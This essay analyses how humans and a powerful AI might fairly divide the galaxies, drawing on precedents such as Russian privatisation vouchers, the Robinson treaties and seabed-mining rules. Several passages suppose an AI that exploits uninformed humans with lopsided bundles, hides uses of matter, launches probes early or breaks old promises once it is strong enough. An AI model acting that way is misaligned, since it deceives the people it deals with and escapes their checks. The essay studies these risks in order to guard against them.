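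If each gap is ten times longer than the one before, the eighth instalment doesn't fall due for 100 million years. That should be long enough for anyone to learn what a galaxy is good for. (The tenth would fall due after ten billion years, when most of the galaxies would be out of reach, so the later gaps would have to be shorter.)

The agreement must also let later instalments make up for earlier ones. If each instalment were calculated separately, humans who learned the truth after two instalments would get two-sevenths of the remaining 80% and end with 46 points.

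The critique's preferred approach would be to divide space by distance, allocating everything within 1,000 light-years now and leaving each later shell, another 1,000 light-years deep, to some future contest or civic process. The first shell holds roughly ten million stars, so almost everything would remain unallocated. The approach would also require about 16 million separate decisions.

Instalments don't help people who learn nothing between them. If the AI keeps quiet for a century, people will be just as ignorant when the next 10% comes up. An agreement to wait therefore needs a duty to disclose, and probably some money for human research.

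*How to make the future better* proposes making major agreements about space explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. The term could be measured in calendar years or in the amount of computing done. Humans should insist on calendar years. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people could do a thousand years' worth of computing in one year, and the agreement might expire before people had finished debating it.

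Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements. Its members started renegotiating them after five years, and permanent agreements took effect four years later. According to *How to make the future better*, the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States. They also let those countries improve their position. Comsat, the American member, started with about 61% of the votes, and the permanent agreements limited any member to 40%. But the United States needed the other countries, because an international phone call needs someone at the other end, and an AI may not need humans in the same way.

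### What waiting costs

The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. By Toby Ord's estimate, the reachable universe loses about one part in five billion each year, or four of its 20 billion galaxies. A century's delay would put about 400 galaxies out of reach, and a million years' delay would put four million out of reach, which is 0.02% of the total. Stars also burn fuel during a delay, though the Sun uses only about a ten-billionth of its usable fuel in a year.

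Four hundred galaxies is a huge loss by ordinary standards, but it is tiny beside the amount in dispute. Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), arguing that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years in settling space if it cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. Suppose waiting gives people like Ana a 1% chance of discovering their claim to two-sevenths of the galaxies. That chance is worth an average of 0.29% of all the galaxies to them, and the expansion of the universe would take about 14 million years to put that many out of reach.

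The AI could object that it shares the loss and gains nothing from the wait, but it could start using half of the galaxies immediately, before anyone had estimated g, the humans' score for the galaxies. By the earlier formula, (g − 50)/g, humans who keep Earth have a claim to at most half of the galaxies, even if g is 100.

It would make sense for the AI to start with the farther half. Expansion takes the farthest galaxies first, and wouldn't reach the nearer half for more than three billion years. The two sides could hold the nearer half in reserve until humans understood what they were dividing. The AI would have some grounds for complaint, since the farther galaxies take longer to reach and those near the edge can never send anything back. (The limit of one half also assumes that humans and the AI have equal claims to begin with. Someone who thinks humans are owed more would need a larger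 reserve.)

The larger drawbacks of waiting are political. *Introducing Plan A* discusses a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, and identifies the treaty's collapse as the biggest risk of going too slowly. A dispute over Ukraine disrupted the New START nuclear weapons treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A promise to share the galaxies in a million years would have to last far longer than any human institution has.

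Humans might also grow weaker as they waited. If they were promised two-sevenths of the galaxies and the promise had a one-in-three chance of being kept, their expected share would be about 9.5%. They would do better to take a tenth immediately, if they could hold on to it.

Delay also has to bind both sides. If the AI sends out ships while humans are still studying the galaxies, humans will have nothing left to negotiate over. *How to make the future better* suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, or allow it only for science. Such a clause would probably meet little opposition now, because hardly anyone expects it to matter soon. Forethought points out that stopping a race could also save energy, since racers might burn a great deal of it just to launch more and faster probes. It is also much easier to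 watch for departures from one solar system than to police billions of galaxies afterwards.

### Shares that nobody can sell

The critique proposes going further than a waiting period by giving every person a share of space and banning all transfers, including loans secured on the share and thousand-year leases. Similar restrictions already exist. Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits, and nearly every country forbids people to sell a kidney. If a galaxy amounts to years of life, as the critique claims, selling one is more like selling part of your future than selling a house.

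Russia's voucher programme is its cautionary example. In October 1992, the government began giving a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles to nearly every citizen, about 148 million people. People could exchange the voucher for shares in a state company, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, said that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars. Vouchers sold on the street for about $4 to $20. The economists Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who had advised the government, calculated that voucher auction prices valued all of Russian industry at less than $12 billion, about as much as one large American food company. The auction price for Gazprom, the gas monopoly, implied a value of around $250 million, but by 1997 the stock market valued it at around $40 billion.

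Ordinary people selling their vouchers cheaply explains only part of what happened next. In most companies, managers and workers ended up with the majority of the shares, because the rules let them buy 51% on easy terms, and managers then bought out many of the workers. Several of the most famous fortunes came from a later scheme that didn't use vouchers, so a ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented them. In 1995 and 1996, the government put up stakes in its best companies as security for loans, and the banks that organised the auctions mostly won them. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank got 45% of the oil company Yukos for $159 million.

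The Russian case supports the ban less strongly than the critique suggests, but it does show how little people may accept for something they can't value, particularly when they need money. Prices in Russia rose about 25-fold in 1992, and a family could sensibly have taken $10 for a voucher whose value it couldn't judge.

Alaska is a more encouraging precedent. In 1971, Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by transferring 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations owned by Alaska Natives. Shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years. As the deadline approached, many people feared that outsiders would gain the land by buying the corporations. Congress changed the law so that each corporation's ban would continue unless its shareholders voted to end it. The same default would be sensible for galaxies, since a ban with a fixed end date would expire whether or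 not people had learned anything.

A ban has an obvious drawback: it blocks trades that would help both sides. If everyone were like Ben and humans held two-sevenths of the galaxies, that share would be worth 1.4 points to them and almost 23 to the AI, so the AI could offer a great deal in exchange. One reply in the critique is that societies already forbid some voluntary sales, such as selling oneself into slavery. Another is that nearly everyone would find some use for a share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home. The first reply seems weak in Ben's case, because he would be giving up something he doesn't want. The second is plausible for a nearby star but not for a galaxy from which nothing can return.

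Other people doubt that a ban is necessary. One commenter on the scenario argued that there isn't enough money on Earth to buy most people out, even if they care only mildly about their part of the universe. Whether that is true depends on the price per galaxy. An online estimate puts all the world's assets at about $500 trillion. If 20 billion galaxies were worth that much in total, each would cost $25,000, and buying out everyone's equal share of 2.5 galaxies would take every asset in the world. At $250 a galaxy, it would take only 1% of those assets, and each seller would receive $625.

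People who hold out for $25,000 are therefore safe, but they already think galaxies are valuable, and the people who might need protection would accept $625. An AI could also offer things that no one can buy today, such as another century of healthy life, so the amount of money now in the world hardly limits what it can offer.

The same estimate comes with a reason why the price might not fall much below $250. If a few people bought the galaxies for almost nothing, whoever held power a thousand years later would probably call the auction unfair and cancel it. That risk might discourage humans from buying very cheaply, but it wouldn't discourage an AI that expected to hold the power itself.

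A short lease would allow some trade without a final sale. The AI could use a galaxy for a thousand years, pay for it, and hand it back. But a lease protects the owner only if the galaxy still has resources when it is returned. An AI that only collected starlight would use up nothing, because the light would otherwise have escaped into space, but one that fed the stars into black holes would return a galaxy without stars.

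### A price that can rise

If neither side knows what a thing is worth, the seller can ask for a price that will rise if the thing proves valuable. The Anishinaabe peoples of the upper Great Lakes did this in 1850, when they ceded a vast territory north of Lakes Huron and Superior to the British Crown in the two Robinson treaties. Miners had already arrived, but nobody knew how much ore the land held, and the Crown's negotiator had little to spend. He offered £4,000 at once and £1,100 a year, less than two dollars a person. The Anishinaabe accepted this in return for a promise that the annual payment would rise if the land produced enough revenue for the government to pay more without making a loss.

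In 1875 the payment rose to $4 a person and stayed there for almost 150 years, while companies took timber, nickel and other minerals from the land. Under the treaties, payments above that level depended on what the Queen was "graciously pleased to order", and the governments treated this as permission to leave the payment unchanged. The Anishinaabe had few ways to make them pay more. From 1927 to 1951, Canadian law made it an offence to raise money for claims like theirs without the government's consent.

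In *Ontario v. Restoule* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled unanimously that the Crown had broken its promise. It held that the Crown must regularly consider whether it can afford an increase and must decide honourably whether to pay more than $4, a decision judges can review. The Huron communities had already agreed to a settlement of 10 billion Canadian dollars for past payments. The court gave the governments six months to negotiate an amount with the Superior communities or, if that failed, to set one themselves, subject to review.

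The clause eventually brought in a great deal of money, which a final price wouldn't have done, but generations of people who should have received it died first. The drafting made this delay easier because the treaties set no date for reviewing the payment and no formula for increasing it, and left the party that owed the money to decide whether it could afford more.

An agreement with an AI could be stricter, and the simplest version would give humans a fixed fraction of whatever usable energy the galaxies produced. If a galaxy yielded a hundred times as much as anyone had expected, humans would receive a hundred times as much from it without a new negotiation. The agreement would therefore work well even if nobody knew how much a galaxy could produce. But somebody would still have to choose the fraction without knowing what the energy is good for, and the right fraction is two-sevenths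 if people are like Ana and zero if they are like Ben.

The agreement could fix the formula now and leave g to be measured later. Humans would receive (g − 50)/g of the galaxies, and a randomly chosen panel, briefed by both sides, would measure g every century. The division would then move closer to ex post fairness as evidence accumulated. The formula would have to apply whether g rose or fell, so humans like Dan would give something back.

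Reopening the agreement also discourages the AI from developing its galaxies. If the AI spent a million years turning a galaxy into something useful and a new panel then awarded that galaxy to humans, the AI would do better to use its other galaxies quickly and wastefully before the next review than to develop another one. The agreement could avoid most of this problem by taking any increase in the human share from untouched galaxies, which is another reason to keep a reserve.

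### Letting the less informed side choose

When one party cuts and another chooses, the chooser never has to say what any piece is worth. Arunachaleswaran, Barman and Rathi (2019), in *Fair Division with a Secretive Agent*, extend this to any number of parties. They show how to divide a cake, the rent of a shared house or a set of separate items using the valuations of everyone but one person. That person then takes whichever share she likes, and the others can always divide what is left without envy, or nearly so. (With separate items, some envy may remain, but removing a single item from the envied share would end it.)

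In the simplest case, two AIs value everything alike. Someone makes three bundles that both AIs consider equally good, and humans take one. Neither AI minds which, because the remaining two are worth the same to both. When the AIs have different valuations, suitable bundles are harder to construct, but the theorem guarantees that they exist.

If humans chose last, nobody would need to estimate their informed preferences before dividing the resources. In the running example, the AI gives Earth 20 points and the galaxies 80. It could make two bundles that it values at 50 points each, one with Earth and three-eighths of the galaxies and the other with the remaining five-eighths. Humans would take the bundle with Earth. That bundle is worth 56.25 points by their informed valuation, which is more than they would get from the equal-income market, and nobody would have needed to know that valuation.

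But an AI that did the cutting would have no reason to make the bundles equal if it knew that humans undervalued galaxies.

| The two bundles | Informed humans get | AI gets | Uninformed humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and 3/8 of the galaxies, or 5/8 of the galaxies | 56.25 | 50 | 56.25 | 50 |
| Earth and 2/7 of the galaxies, or 5/7 of the galaxies | 50 | 57.1 | 50 | 57.1 |
| Earth, or all the galaxies | 70 | 20 | 30 | 80 |

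(The points for humans all use their informed valuation. In the second row, informed humans have no preference between the bundles, and the table assumes they keep Earth.)

The AI would offer informed humans the second cut, because under the third they would take the galaxies and leave it with Earth. But the third cut is its best option with uninformed humans, who would pick Earth and think the AI had been generous. The right to choose is therefore valuable only to people who can compare the bundles' value. Having someone else make the bundles from the AI's stated valuation wouldn't help much, because the AI could claim to value Earth and the galaxies equally and get the same third cut.

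People who can't tell which bundle is better could toss a coin. The two bundles are worth 100 points in total to informed humans, so a random choice gives them 50 on average, however the AI divides things. The toss requires no information about the bundles, so the AI can't influence the result by misleading people. But if one bundle included Earth, humans would have an even chance of losing their home, which hardly anyone would accept. Random assignment would work better for the galaxies alone. Once the two sides had agreed how many each should get, they could divide the galaxies into a million lots and assign them at random. If some contained a rare kind of matter that only the AI knew how to use, humans would very probably receive their fair proportion of it.

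Negotiators on the law of the sea tried the method of letting the other side choose, and they understood that the chooser would need information. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then the American secretary of state, promoted a compromise between countries whose companies could mine the deep seabed and poorer countries that couldn't. Under the 1982 UN convention, a company that wants to mine must propose an area big enough for two operations, divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and hand over all its data on both. The International Seabed Authority, which manages the seabed beyond national waters, then has 45 days to choose one part, or up to 90 if it asks an independent expert to check that the company has handed over everything. It reserves that part for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.

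The Authority can use the data to compare the sites, so the applicant has a reason to make them equal. If the applicant could keep its surveys secret, it could divide the area so that the best ore lay in a part that looked poor. For galaxies, the corresponding rule would require the AI to disclose everything it knew about both bundles before humans chose, and would let someone independent check the disclosure. Checking would be the difficult part, because an expert can tell if a survey has missing pages but may not notice that an AI has left out a use of matter that no human has imagined.

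The rule's later history is discouraging in other ways. It was designed for metallic nodules, which lie scattered over wide plains. When the Authority wrote rules for other kinds of deposit in 2010 and 2012, it let applicants offer a stake in a joint venture instead of a second site, partly because those deposits are so patchy that finding two equal sites would take a lot of expensive exploration. The Enterprise never became a working mining company. Several of the sites reserved for developing countries went to firms sponsored by Nauru and Tonga that now belong to The Metals Company, which is based in Canada.

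The poorer countries received good sites but still needed a foreign company to use them. Humans who own billions of galaxies could be in the same position if the AI had the only ships that could reach them. It could charge whatever it liked for the journey and might capture most of the value of the human share without breaking any rule. An agreement on shares would also need to provide the means of using them.

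### Whether a stronger AI would honour a later claim

In 2025 The Metals Company asked the United States for permission to mine the Pacific seabed. The United States has never joined the convention, so mining with its permission would bypass the Authority. Every agreement that leaves something for later carries a similar risk, because a party strong enough to ignore the agreement may do so once waiting becomes inconvenient. If an AI promises to reopen the price in a thousand years, humans have to rely on what it will want then, whereas if it pays in full today, they at least have what it paid.

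If property rights don't survive, a possibility that *on owning galaxies* takes seriously, neither a reopening clause nor any other kind of claim will. The clause needs separate attention if AIs mostly respect property but could still gain by breaking one old promise to humans.

Assadi's argument that AIs would protect property for fear of losing their own next supports these agreements less than it supports ownership. Taking someone's galaxy is obviously theft, but an AI that reviewed its payments every century and always found that it couldn't afford an increase would look much more respectable, and other AIs might see no threat in it. Canada protected most people's property during the years when it paid the Anishinaabe $4. Other AIs could help enforce a clause only if they could recognise a breach, such as a missed date or a payment below a published figure.

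Distance makes enforcement even harder. In an example from Forethought, Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, each agree to run something the other wants. If Andy cheats, Earl can't find out for more than two million years, and he will have kept his side of the bargain all that time. He might not even be able to tell from that distance what Andy's computers were running. No message or payment sent from the farthest galaxies after ships arrive there could ever reach Earth.

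Forethought's proposed guard on each colonising probe could enforce such contracts on the spot. The guards could also accept new instructions from an authority that everyone recognised, so a later change in the human share could reach existing colonies close enough to receive the signal. This would give one design a great deal of power. A fault common to all the guards could endanger every colony, and a bad set of rules might be impossible to change. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without very strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow code.

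Humans would also have to be sure that the guards weren't loyal to the AI on the other side of the agreement. They would be in the best position to insist on this before the first probes left, while the AI still wanted them to sign. Once a probe had left for a distant galaxy without a guard, no one could reach it to add one.
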